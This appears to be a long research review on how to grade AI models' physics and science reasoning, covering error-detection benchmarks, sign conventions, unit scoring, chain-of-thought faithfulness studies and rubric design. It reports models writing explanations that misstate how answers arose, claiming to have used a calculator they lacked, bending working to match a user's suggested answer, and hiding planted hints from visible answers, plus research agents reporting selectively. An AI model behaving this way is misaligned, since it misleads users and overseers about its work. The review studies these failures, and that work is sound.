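Five of the twelve models, including the top two in the table, detected at least 96.7% of the errors with at most 4% false alarms in both versions of the test. But most of the planted errors were easy to see. More than half changed the result by over 20%, and a program that only flagged unusual-looking results, without doing any calculation, caught 37% of the planted errors with 5% false alarms.

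Without the worksheet, most of the weaker models rejected more results but were no better at telling correct results from incorrect ones. The two gpt-oss models detected more errors, but they also rejected many more correct results. Each of the 37 times gpt-oss-120b rejected a correct result in this version, the "corrected" value it gave was wrong.

These false alarms would matter even more in a hospital, where few calculations contain errors. Suppose 100 of 10,000 calculations are wrong. At the rates in the table, GPT-6 Luna, judging from the result alone, would flag about 95 of the wrong ones and about 1,190 of the 9,900 correct ones, so only 7% of its alarms would point to a real error.

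A further test focused on solvers who omit a distance correction in radiotherapy problems. Radiation weakens with the square of the distance from its source. In these problems, the staff calibrate the machine at a point slightly further from the source than the patient's tumour, so the beam is stronger at the tumour than at the calibration point. A solver who doesn't correct for this prescribes 3.0% to 6.5% too many monitor units. The correction is a ratio of distances, so checking units won't reveal its absence, and a 5% tolerance would accept the smaller errors.

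Nusrat gave six models 20 worksheets that left out the correction but followed correctly from the formulas they stated. GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 found the omission every time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 accepted 17 of the worksheets and also omitted the correction in all 20 of its own calculations. GPT-6 Luna accepted 16, even though it included the correction in 17 of its own 20 calculations. A model can therefore apply a correction in its own work and still not notice when it is missing from someone else's.

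The result-only version was harder for some models. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 6 of 20 wrong results, although it had made no mistakes in its own calculations. Claude Sonnet 5.5 accepted all 20 wrong results and rejected 19 of 20 correct ones, because it recalculated each result with the same omission. Nusrat chose this test after seeing the main results, so it illustrates how a check can fail but can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

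### When an answer must declare its convention

A convention is a choice of sign, unit, definition or normalisation that changes how a result is written but not the fact it describes. Suppose a gas does 100 J of work on its surroundings while its internal energy rises by 50 J. Many physics textbooks count work done *by* the gas as positive and write ΔU = Q − W, where ΔU is the change in internal energy, Q is the heat supplied and W is the work. Many chemistry textbooks count work done *on* the gas as positive and write ΔU = Q + W. The work is +100 J under the physics convention and −100 J under the chemistry one, but the heat is 150 J under both.

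Mixing the two conventions gives a physically wrong answer. A solver who takes W = +100 J from the physics textbook and puts it into the chemistry formula gets Q = −50 J, which means the gas released heat, when it actually absorbed heat.

A tolerance doesn't help when the solver and the reference use opposite sign conventions. If the reference answer is r and the solver writes −r, the difference is 2|r|, an error of 200%. Accepting either sign would allow for both conventions but also pass every genuine sign error. A better grader stores one accepted value for each legitimate convention and compares the answer with the value for the convention the solver declared.

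A solver needs to declare a convention only when several are in common use, the question doesn't specify one and the choice changes the answer. If the question specifies a convention, the solver only has to follow it, and if everyone in the field uses the same one, readers will assume it.

*PHYRD* follows this principle. In the ambiguous problem described earlier, solvers could differentiate with respect to either N or log N, as long as they declared their choice and kept to it. The graders applied this ruling to every model. The two choices can give very different answers. For f = N², the derivative is 2N with respect to N and 2N² with respect to the natural logarithm of N, which gives 20 and 200 at N = 10.

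In another problem, about how gravitons scatter, the graders accepted alternative choices of polarisation and overall phase if the solver used them consistently. A problem about rotations defined its quantities and asked for a combination of two of them. DeepSeek v4 Pro kept those definitions but got the negative of the correct result. The graders counted this as a calculation error, because a different convention could have explained the reversed sign only if the model had used it throughout.

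MedPhysBench, by contrast, uses a program that accepts only one value, so the question has to determine the convention, sometimes by naming a published protocol. One calibration problem named an American protocol whose reference temperature is 22 °C, but Claude Opus 5.5 used 20 °C, the reference temperature in an international protocol. This changed the dose by 0.7%, which exceeded the 0.5% tolerance. Marking the answer wrong was fair, because the reference temperature has to match the one used to calibrate the detector.

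Writing the convention into the question can also introduce errors. While testing the benchmark, Nusrat found five prompts that allowed more than one defensible method and rewrote them all. In one, about adding an extra layer to a concrete shielding wall, the new wording stated a different rule from the one in the official report on which the problem was based. Three answers from two models followed the official rule and lost the mark. They departed from the question's instructions, but an engineer would be right to prefer them.

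### Giving the unit its own point

Some rubrics score the unit separately. *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,334 handwritten solutions by university students to electric circuit problems. Its rubric deducts points separately for a wrong equation, a flawed method, a wrong or missing unit, a miscalculation and an incomplete answer. A student who writes Ohm's law as R = I/V and gives a current in the wrong unit might lose 0.02 points for the equation and 0.01 for the unit, and can then see that the equation was the more serious mistake.

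This detail makes grading harder. GPT-5.1 graded 513 of the solutions from transcriptions that experts had checked. It agreed with the expert graders in 89% of cases about whether a solution contained any mistake, but in only 78% about which types of mistake it contained. For a graduate teaching assistant, the figures were 84% and 82%. Sun and colleagues don't report agreement on units separately, but they found that models transcribing handwriting sometimes misread a unit or drop a minus sign. About a fifth of such character-level errors led to a wrong grade.

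A separate point for the unit seems less useful for training models. In *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Lilienthal, Mukherjee and Horawalavithana (2026) trained two small models on physics problems with images. The correct answer was worth 0.50 of the reward and the correct unit 0.10, and most of the rest was for naming the right physical principle and for sound reasoning. During training, Molmo 2's share of responses with a correct unit rose from 70% to 86%, while its score for correct answers stayed near 0.06 out of 1. Gemma 4's share rose from 77% to 88%, while its score for correct answers fell from 0.26 to 0.14. These figures cover only responses in the required format.

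The likely reason is that the unit is often easy to guess. When a question asks for a speed in metric units, a model can guess "m/s" and earn that point without solving the problem. Among attempts at the same problem, the correlation between a correct unit and a correct answer was only 0.24 for Molmo 2 and 0.35 for Gemma 4, compared with 0.64 and 0.72 for sound reasoning and a correct answer. Lilienthal and colleagues point out that these figures may be too high because one judge model gave all the scores for a response at once.

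A rubric with a separate point for units must specify how to score the number when the unit is wrong. If the correct answer is 9.9 m/s and a solver who writes "9.9 km/h" loses only the unit point, the solver still gets credit for a speed that is too low by a factor of 3.6. It makes more sense to award the answer point only if the number and unit together are correct, and to use the unit score to record the type of mistake.

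## Explanations that misstate how the answer arose or why it holds

A solver might remember 9.9 m/s from a textbook and then write out the energy argument. The argument is valid and justifies the block's speed, but the explanation is unfaithful because it misreports where the number came from. Another solver might work from free fall and say so. That explanation reports the method truthfully but gives the wrong physical mechanism, so it misstates why the result holds.

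The two failures need different tests. To check whether an explanation is faithful, evaluators change something in the question or the working and see how the model responds. To check whether a stated mechanism is right, they work out what it would imply under other conditions and compare that with measurements or a simulation.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They built a simplified copy of the network from parts called features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea, such as "this number ends in 9". They traced which features activated which others on the way to an answer.

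Researchers found that a language model used two parallel routes to add 36 and 59. One estimates the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives about 92. The other determines only the last digit, which is 5 because the numbers end in 6 and 9. Combining the two results gives 95.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got its answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced this conversation too and found the same features active as before.

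The carrying explanation is a correct proof that 36 + 59 = 95, so process grading would give it full marks, but it doesn't describe the calculation that produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to do arithmetic by a different process, so its explanations may not match its calculations. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found another unfamiliar method in three mid-sized models. They found that the models represent numbers as points on a helix, and they propose that the models add by manipulating these helices.

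A trace comes before the answer and can influence it, unlike the explanation in the 36 + 59 example, which the model gave after its one-word answer. Lindsey and colleagues also examined three traces. In one, the model had to find √0.64, and it did take the square root of 64. In another, it had to find cos(23423), which it can't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the researchers saw no sign of any real calculation.

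The third trace also involved cos(23423), which the model had to multiply by 5. This time the user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model divided 4 by 5 and wrote the result, 0.8, as the value of the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its working to match. But in the square-root problem, the model reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

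These are a few selected successes. The researchers estimate that their method gives a satisfying picture for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also checked some of their conclusions on the real model. For instance, when it was predicting the year of a journal volume, they replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with the "9 plus 9" feature, and the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

### Planted hints

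Most evaluators can't trace a model's features, but they can change a suggested answer and see what happens. The usual test has four steps:

1. Ask the question and record the model's answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the trace mentions the hint.

The score is the share of switched answers whose trace mentions the hint. The hint is the only difference between the two prompts, so it probably caused the switch, as long as the model's answers to the same prompt don't vary much from run to run.

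*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an early test from 2023, in which Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in multiple-choice examples so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong. Their accuracy fell by up to 36%, and their traces contained arguments for the chosen option but no mention of the pattern. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to write long traces. When a hint changed the answer, the trace mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1.

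In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated this test on 12 open-weight models with 498 multiple-choice questions, many of them on graduate-level science. The share of traces that mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also depended on the kind of hint and on how the evaluator defined a mention. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 switched answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

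Young also ran a keyword search on both the models' private working and the answers they showed to the user. The models acknowledged the hint in their private working about 87.5% of the time, but in only 28.6% of the visible answers. A grader who sees only the finished solution would therefore miss most of these admissions. The private working can also mislead. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites an experiment that examined models' internal activity and found that some had settled on an answer early but kept writing out reasoning.

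Newer models still leave things that influenced their answers out of their reasoning traces. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. They gave the models cues about the user's beliefs, for instance about politics, either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as a search of the user's email. Among answers that followed the cue, every model's traces recorded a decision to tailor the answer less often when the cue came from a tool, by between 8 and 77 percentage points. The researchers also measured the share of all cued answers that followed the cue without recording that decision. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between tool cues and user cues on this measure by at most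 7 points.

These questions ask for opinions, so the rates don't carry over to physics problems. But a scientific agent also gets much of its information from tools, and it could come across an expected result in a file or an old report. The study didn't include the leading closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Most hint tests use wrong hints, because a switch to a wrong answer is easy to attribute to the hint. But a correct hint can produce a right answer with invented working, which is the case that matters most here. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) collected such cases by adding "I think the answer is…, but I'm not sure" to questions that a model had got wrong. The researchers kept a case if the model then answered correctly and its trace didn't refer to the hint. They rejected only three traces for mentioning deference to the hint.

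One result suggests that models disclose correct hints less often than wrong ones. Young reports that when Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If other models behave similarly, tests with wrong hints will overstate how faithful the reasoning traces behind correct answers are.

Evaluators can also change something that should affect the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Conmy and colleagues (2025) asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" The models sometimes answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. The researchers tentatively suggest that some models lean towards "yes" or "no" and then write an argument to fit. The highest rate of these contradictions for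 any model was 13%, compared with 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 therefore looks almost perfectly faithful in this test, although it looks very unfaithful in another.

### What a missing hint shows

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a trace can leave out the hint and still describe the reasoning correctly. Suppose a solver first gets 14 m/s for the block. After a hint that a professor thinks the answer is 9.9, the solver starts again, uses conservation of energy and gets 9.9. A solution that gives only the energy argument is incomplete, because it omits the hint that prompted the second attempt, but it accurately describes how the solver reached 9.9.

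To see how often this might happen, Zaman and Srivastava took three small models' traces that had failed the hint test and put them through other tests. In one, they replaced the whole trace with an ellipsis and checked whether the answer changed, which would show that the trace had mattered. More than 20% of the traces passed this test in many of the settings, and 60% passed in one. Another test makes the model unlearn one reasoning step at a time and checks whether its answer changes. For one model, at least half of the traces they could test this way passed.

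Barez and colleagues divide faithfulness into four conditions, which help to explain why the tests disagree:

- *Causal relevance:* changing a step would change the conclusion.
- *Causal dependence:* the conclusion comes from the stated reasoning and not from something else.
- *Completeness:* the explanation discloses every critical cause of the conclusion.
- *Soundness:* the reasoning meets the relevant standards, such as those of logic.

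The hint test mainly checks whether the trace is complete, and the ellipsis test mainly checks whether the answer depends on the trace at all, so a trace can fail one and pass the other. The fourth condition, soundness, fits less well. Barez and colleagues concede that a faithful trace may be unsound, because the model may have reasoned badly, but then call all four conditions jointly necessary. Leaving soundness out is clearer, because the solver who used free fall and said so gave a faithful account of an unsound argument.

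Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k would mention the hint. If c of n sampled traces mention it, that chance is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces out of n. With a professor's opinion as the hint and k = 16, one model reached almost 0.9. The researchers take such increases as evidence that many traces are merely incomplete.

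The number can be high even when few traces mention the hint. If 16 of 128 traces mention it, the formula gives 0.9 for k = 16, but a person who reads a single trace would see no mention of the hint seven times out of eight. Extra samples hardly helped when the hint was hidden in the prompt's formatting.

A careful reader can sometimes see, without running an experiment, that a trace is incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe a model's solution for the perimeter of a right triangle with shorter sides of 5 and 12 cm. The model wrongly calculates the hypotenuse as 16 cm, then adds "13" to the other two sides and gets the correct perimeter, 30 cm. The written steps would give 33 cm, so the 13 must have come from somewhere else.

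### Does a valid proof need to be faithful?

A valid proof justifies an answer even if it is not faithful to how the model reached it. The argument about carrying the 1 proves that 36 + 59 = 95, no matter how the model found the number. Mo (2026) defends this view in *Position: The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, using the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between how scientists discover an idea and how they justify it. August Kekulé claimed to have found the structure of benzene in a dream, but the dream was not evidence for or against the structure. Similarly, neural networks found patterns in knot theory that suggested new conjectures. Nobody could follow the networks' reasoning, but the resulting theorems are justified because mathematicians proved them.

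One reason to require faithfulness is that people often also use explanations to predict what a model will do next. Someone who believes that a model carries digits would expect it to add 20-digit numbers as reliably as two-digit ones, but a model that combines an estimate with a table of last digits might not be that reliable. Barez and colleagues estimate that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning relied on traces as an account of the model's internal computation. A valid proof would mislead those researchers if it misstated how the model reached its answer.

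Another reason is that many scientific arguments contain premises about what the solver did. An arithmetic proof has no such premises, so a reader can check every line, but "I ran the simulation and the temperature rose by 3 degrees" is evidence only if the run took place. Similarly, a claimed series expansion like GPT-4o's doesn't support the answer if the model never carried it out. Even a true report can mislead if it leaves out how the solver chose the result. Suppose an agent tests 20 useless drugs and reports only the one that passed a test with a 5% false positive rate. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%, so the published result is weak evidence that the drug works, although every number in it is correct.

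Mo cites a study of two automated research systems that found this kind of selective reporting, along with leaked data and flattering choices of benchmark. Reviewers could easily miss these problems in the finished papers and needed the logs and code to detect them. Mo therefore wants software to record an agent's actions automatically as it works in fields without proofs. Limiting the requirement to those fields seems right, because readers can fully check a proof without knowing how it was produced, but they need a record to check an argument that rests on reported actions.

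### Right result, wrong mechanism

Even a faithful report of real calculations can give the wrong reason for a result. Eulig (2026) studied this failure in *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, using a simulation of a particle detector buried in ice. The task was to find out whether the arrival times of light at one detector module can distinguish muons from electrons. A muon is a heavier relative of the electron, and both give off light when they move through ice faster than light travels through it.

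A muon travels in a straight line and gives off light at a fixed angle, so only a short stretch of its path sends light directly to the detector. That light arrives within a few nanoseconds, and a small amount of scattered and secondary light arrives later. An electron sets off a compact shower of particles whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds. One good way to tell them apart is therefore to measure the share of an event's photons that arrive within about 1 nanosecond of the first. This share, called the early fraction, is higher for muons.

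An alternative is the standard deviation of the arrival times, σ. Over many runs, σ is larger for muons than for electrons when they pass 20 or 25 m from the detector, but nearly equal for the two at 10 m.

Eulig gave the task to coding agents (models that write and run their own programs) under four prompts. An episode counts as "correct answer, wrong mechanism" if the agent's result holds up on its own data but its explanation contradicts the data or is more general than the tests support.

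| Prompt | What the agent received | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The question only | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| B | The question and five compulsory steps, one of them on what could be wrong | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| C | The formula for the early fraction and the physics behind it | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| D | Background information that was partly false | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
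| Total | | 4 of 20 | 3 of 8 |

In the three episodes under prompt A, the agents measured "early" light as the share of photons in the first 20–25% of each event's duration. At 10 m this share was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, and the agents concluded that the electron's compact shower produces a sharper burst at the start. But electron events contained about eight times as many photons, so they were more likely to include a few very late ones, which stretched the duration. If the last photon arrives after 400 nanoseconds instead of 40, the first quarter lasts 100 nanoseconds instead of 10 and includes most of the shower. With a fixed window of 1 nanosecond, the same data gave 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons, the opposite of what the agents had concluded.

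Prompt D stated that electrons should have the higher early fraction. All five Claude agents calculated the fraction and correctly rejected the claim. One of them, in episode 19, then chose σ as the best measure, saying that the geometry of a muon's path spreads the arrival times by 10–15 nanoseconds. But the values in its own table were 6.73 nanoseconds for muons at 10 m and 6.52 for electrons. It also dismissed the early fraction as inconsistent, although muons had the higher fraction at all three distances in its table.

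The muons' spread actually comes from a thin tail of late photons. When Eulig removed the latest 5% of photons from each event, the average σ for muons at 10 m fell from 7.2 to 2.6 nanoseconds. The agent had checked a claim from the prompt against the data but did not check its own claim that way.

The sample is too small to show how common this is. Each prompt had five episodes with Claude and one with each Gemini model, one person classified them all, and they all concern a single simulation. Even if the 20 Claude episodes were a random sample, 4 out of 20 would be consistent with a true rate from about 6% to 44%. Eulig claims only that the failure exists. The zero under prompt B is weaker evidence of good reasoning than it looks, because three of those five agents only counted photons and gave no mechanism that could be wrong.

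The episodes also don't show whether the explanations were faithful. Eulig says the agents' stated reasoning accurately reflects how they reached their conclusions, but acknowledges not having verified this.

### Testing an explanation in another regime

In Eulig's main check, a reviewer identifies the agent's explanation, uses it to predict a result under conditions the agent did not use as support, obtains data for those conditions, and sees whether the prediction holds. The prediction must specify a direction, such as "muons will have the larger spread at 10 m".

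The sloping block shows how this works. Suppose the surface is now rough, with a coefficient of friction μ = 0.2. Friction exerts a force μmg cos θ on the block over the distance h / sin θ, so the energy it takes away is μmgh / tan θ. The rest becomes kinetic energy:

½mv² = mgh − μmgh / tan θ, so v² = 2gh(1 − μ / tan θ).

For a starting height of 5 m this gives:

- at 30 degrees, v² = 98 × (1 − 0.2 / 0.577) = 64 m²/s², so v = 8.0 m/s
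- at 60 degrees, v² = 98 × (1 − 0.2 / 1.732) = 87 m²/s², so v = 9.3 m/s

A block in free fall touches nothing, so friction can't slow it down. The free-fall explanation therefore predicts 9.9 m/s on both the smooth and the rough slope. One measurement on the rough slope refutes it, but testing new angles and heights on a smooth slope never would. The energy explanation still holds once the solver subtracts the work done against friction. A solver who claimed that speed depends only on height, whatever the slope, would also fail the test, because that rule holds only without friction.

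In the detector study, this check flagged four of the seven episodes. Under prompt B, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that electrons have the larger σ at every distance. In its data, this was true at 10 m (5.68 nanoseconds against 4.73) but false at 20 m (9.10 against 10.25) and at 25 m.

The three episodes under prompt A needed a different check, because those agents had noticed that their measure weakened with distance and had limited their claims accordingly. Eulig recalculated the early fraction with a fixed window on the agents' own data and found that muons, not electrons, have the sharper start. This check works only if someone already knows which quantity to calculate, so it suits repeats of known physics better than new discoveries.

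Together the two checks flagged all seven episodes, but Eulig designed them after classifying the episodes, so this result doesn't show how well they would work on new ones. The checks can also refute an explanation but can't confirm one. The free-fall argument, for example, passes on every smooth slope even though it is wrong there.

The checks could also raise false alarms. In Eulig's own figures, only about four photons arrive per event at 25 m, and in 11 of 26 runs of 50 events the early fraction was not higher for muons. A reviewer who relied on one such run could reject the correct explanation. In one of the seven episodes, Gemini 2.5 Flash, under prompt D, said that muons have the larger σ because their tracks are long, and the check flagged this because the check's run at 25 m showed the reverse. Over many runs, muons do have the larger σ at 25 m. The explanation was still wrong,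 since the late tail causes the spread, but the check flagged it only because of a chance fluctuation. A reviewer should collect enough data in the new regime to tell a real reversal from noise.

### Agents that ignore their own results

The agent in episode 19 neglected the evidence against its explanation in its own table. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of neglect in more than 25,000 agent runs. The tasks covered eight areas, such as simulating molecules, identifying the ions in a solution and working out the layout of a hidden electrical circuit.

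To study the reasoning, they took a sample of the traces and labelled each step by its role, for example as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence or a change of belief. They then linked the steps that depended on one another. Evidence with no link to any later step suggests that the agent ignored it. They found that:

- in 68% of traces the agent ignored evidence it had gathered
- in 53% it made a claim without testing it
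- in 26% it revised a belief because evidence had refuted it
- in 7% it brought several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis

According to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* (2026), the 68% comes from 619 annotated tasks, not all 25,000 runs, and counts any task in which the agent ignored evidence at least once. A long trace with one overlooked result therefore counts the same as one in which the agent overlooked everything. The researchers balanced the sample by task, model and difficulty, not by success, so 68% is not the share of *correct* results that lack support.

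Ignoring a result isn't always a fault. Agents ignored evidence most often on tasks with a fixed procedure (82% of traces), and they also performed best on those tasks. If a routine step works as expected, there may be nothing to revise. The 60% rate on tasks that require forming and testing hypotheses is more worrying, because the answers to those tasks are supposed to depend on the evidence.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three language models under test, also did the labelling. On 25 traces, it agreed with human annotators 95.7% of the time, slightly more than the humans agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but some of the agreement may be because an expert had already revised the labels and instructions until the model's annotations matched the expert's own reading.

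The percentages also come from agents built on old models, which much stronger ones have since replaced. The other two models were GPT-4o, in a version from August 2024, and GPT-OSS-120B. Science News says that agents built on reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in steps, have yet to be tested, but Young counts GPT-OSS-120B as a reasoning model.

The study's results on repeated attempts don't depend on the labelling. In ion analysis and in identifying molecules from their spectra, an agent had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in every one of four to six attempts. Showing the agent the first steps of an earlier successful run improved its results on these tasks only when those steps made up nearly the whole solution. On tasks with a fixed procedure, one or two steps were enough.

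## Rubrics that score the reasoning as well as the number

A grader who finds a false step, a guess or a wrong mechanism still has to decide how many marks to deduct. One grader might deduct a single point for treating the sliding block as if in free fall, while another might give the whole solution zero. A rubric sets these deductions in advance, so that graders mark every solution by the same standard.

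### Writing a rubric for the block

The author of a rubric starts from a full solution and divides it into criteria that a solver can meet or miss separately. Each criterion gets points according to how much it matters for the ability the question tests. For the speed of the block, a ten-point rubric might be:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Uses a principle that holds for this block | 3 |
| Puts the right quantities into it | 2 |
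| Obtains a formula for the speed by valid algebra | 2 |
| Calculates correctly from that formula | 1 |
| Gives the answer, 9.9 m/s | 2 |

Two graders should be able to reach the same verdict on each criterion, so "shows good understanding" is too vague. Even "a principle that holds for this block" needs a note with examples, such as three points for conservation of energy and none for free fall.

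If a criterion allows intermediate scores, the rubric should describe what each one means. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tasks that real users gave to AI agents, describes scores of 0, 3, 5, 8 and 10. An 8 means that a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits. The judge must score only what the agent delivered, so a script that never ran gets no credit for results. Where possible, the judge also checks whether a number in the answer appears in the agent's results file.

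**Allowing other methods.** A common objection to rubrics is that they favour the author's method. If the first criterion for the block were "states that a = g sin θ", a solver who used conservation of energy would lose three points despite solving the problem correctly.

The problem is worse when a program compares the solution with a reference text. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Logicality Enriched Methodology for LLM Reasoning*, do this for physics problems. They convert each sentence of the solution and each step of the reference into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then pair the ones that are similar. If π is the share of the solution's sentences that have a partner, and ρ is the share of the reference steps that have one, weighted by their importance and by how close the match is, the score for content is

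F = 2πρ / (π + ρ).

Suppose the reference solves the block problem with forces in five equally important steps: the acceleration, the distance, v² = 2aL, v² = 2gh and 9.9 m/s. A solver who uses conservation of energy writes three sentences, and only the last two, v² = 2gh and 9.9 m/s, match the reference. Even if those two match perfectly, π = 2/3, ρ = 2/5 and F = 0.5. A three-sentence free-fall solution also gets 0.5, because its last two sentences are the same.

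A grader who understands the physics can avoid this by judging whether each solution's own reasoning is valid. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Yuan, Mang and colleagues) requires its rubrics to work for any valid method. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) gave full credit for valid alternatives if the solution showed enough of its reasoning.

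The rubric's author should finish it before reading the solutions it will grade. Otherwise they may be tempted to add a criterion that a favoured model happens to meet. *The Illusion of What If* (2026), which tests how models explain imaginary changes to a situation, freezes a separate rubric for each question. *K-Bench* gives its rubric a version number and a date, so readers can check whether two scores come from the same rules.

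The author should test the rubric on solutions of known quality before using it. For the block problem, these should include sound solutions using energy and using forces, the free-fall solution, and a bare "9.9 m/s". If the energy solution loses points or the free-fall solution passes, the rubric needs changing. An author who finds a fault later has to regrade every solution with the revised rubric.

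All this takes expert time. For the research questions in FrontierScience, Wang and colleagues recruited 45 scientists, who wrote problems that should take a researcher at least three to five hours. At least two other experts reviewed each problem and its rubric, and a final review followed. The researchers published 60 of the just over 200 resulting questions and kept the rest private.

### Three scoring rules

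The simplest way to combine a grader's verdicts on the criteria is to add the points. A stricter rule passes a solution only if both the answer and the reasoning are right. A compromise is to add the points but give none for the answer when the reasoning behind it is flawed.

*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) uses both adding and a version of the strict rule on 615 business questions. If a question has k equally weighted criteria, and cᵢ is 1 when the answer meets criterion i and 0 when it doesn't, the standard score is

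s = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ) / k.

The "complete answer" score is 1 if s = 1, and 0 otherwise. The two scores can differ greatly. A model that independently meets each of ten criteria with 90% probability has an average standard score of 90% but gives a complete answer only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

The ten-point rubric for the block gives these results:

| Solution | Points added | Both required | Answer points withheld |
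|---|---|---|---|
| Energy argument, 9.9 m/s | 10 | Pass | 10 |
| Energy argument, square root miscalculated as 8.9 m/s | 7 | Fail | 7 |
| Free fall, 9.9 m/s | 5 | Fail | 3 |
| Energy argument with the slope's length in place of its height, 14 m/s | 6 | Fail | 6 |
| The same, but with 9.9 m/s written at the end | 7 | Fail | 5 |
| "9.9 m/s" with no working | 2 | Fail | 0 |

Adding the points gives the free-fall solution five out of ten. It loses all five points for the physics but keeps two for its algebra, one for its arithmetic and two for the answer. Adding is useful for seeing which skills a solver has, but it lets points for routine work make up for a wrong principle. With a pass mark of seven, a wrong argument passes whenever the criteria it fails are worth three points or fewer. If the rubric gave only two points to the physics and the other eight to the rest, the free-fall solution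 would pass with eight.

Adding up the points can even reward dishonesty. The solver who put 10 m into the energy equation instead of 5 m calculated 14 m/s, and would earn six points for reporting that result. If the solver replaced it with the correct answer, 9.9 m/s, they would lose the arithmetic point, because the formula doesn't give 9.9 when the height is 10 m, but gain two points for the answer. The total would then be seven, which is enough to pass.

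Requiring both a correct number and sound reasoning prevents this, and it directly measures how often a model gives a justified correct answer. But it gives the same score to the free-fall solver, who misunderstood the physics, and the solver who only made an arithmetic error in a square root. It also gives no credit for partial progress on long problems, where few solutions are entirely correct.

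Withholding the answer points separates those two solvers by four points instead of two and penalizes overwriting a result. Graders then need to agree on which flaws cancel the answer points. Suppose a solver gives the energy argument and adds that a heavier block would arrive sooner, a false remark that the argument doesn't use. This solution drops from ten points to eight if any false statement cancels the answer points, but keeps all ten if only an error the argument relies on does. The narrower criterion better reflects whether the answer is justified. The same choice arises under the rule that requires both.

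### Zero for a forced value

Donaldson and colleagues were particularly strict about withholding credit. They gave university physics problems to models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 and marked the solutions with exam mark schemes. A final value earned credit only if sound reasoning supported it, and a model that forced the correct value out of flawed steps scored zero.

The paper doesn't make clear whether the zero applies to the whole problem or only to the marks for the final value. If it applies to the whole problem, the solver who calculated 14 m/s but wrote 9.9 would score six points less than by reporting 14. That penalty gives solvers a strong reason not to disguise a failed calculation, but it ignores the evidence that this solver chose the right principle.

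Under this scheme, two models from early 2025 scored close to 99% in classical and quantum mechanics. A high score here is better evidence of sound reasoning than the same score from answer-only grading, as long as the markers notice when a model forces a value. In that part of the study, the markers marked only the first of each model's three solutions in full. They scanned the other two for key steps and results, and marked all three in full if they found an error. This scan could miss a forced value, since a solution that contains one may still have the expected steps and the right number.

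### Reporting two scores

Some evaluators avoid the choice of rule by reporting the answer and the reasoning separately. In *PhysElite*, a set of 11,586 olympiad-level physics problems, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) give each solution an answer score of 0 or 1 and a process score. For the process score, a judge model divides the solution into its key steps and scores each step 1 if it is correct, 0.5 if partly correct and 0 if wrong. The judge works from the solution's own derivation and doesn't require it to follow the reference. Three judge models score every solution, and the researchers average their scores.

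| Solver | Correct answers | Process score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.2 | 33.7% | 47.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1% | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24.0% | 42.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 7.5% | 20.2 |
| Prize-winning secondary-school students | 48.5% | 65.2 |

Grok-4.2 gave the most correct answers of the 18 models, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best process score. All the models scored higher for process than for answers. Xu and colleagues conclude that models often get part of the way through a problem before failing. That seems right, but part of the gap comes from the scoring, because one late mistake reduces the answer score to zero and leaves the marks for earlier steps intact.

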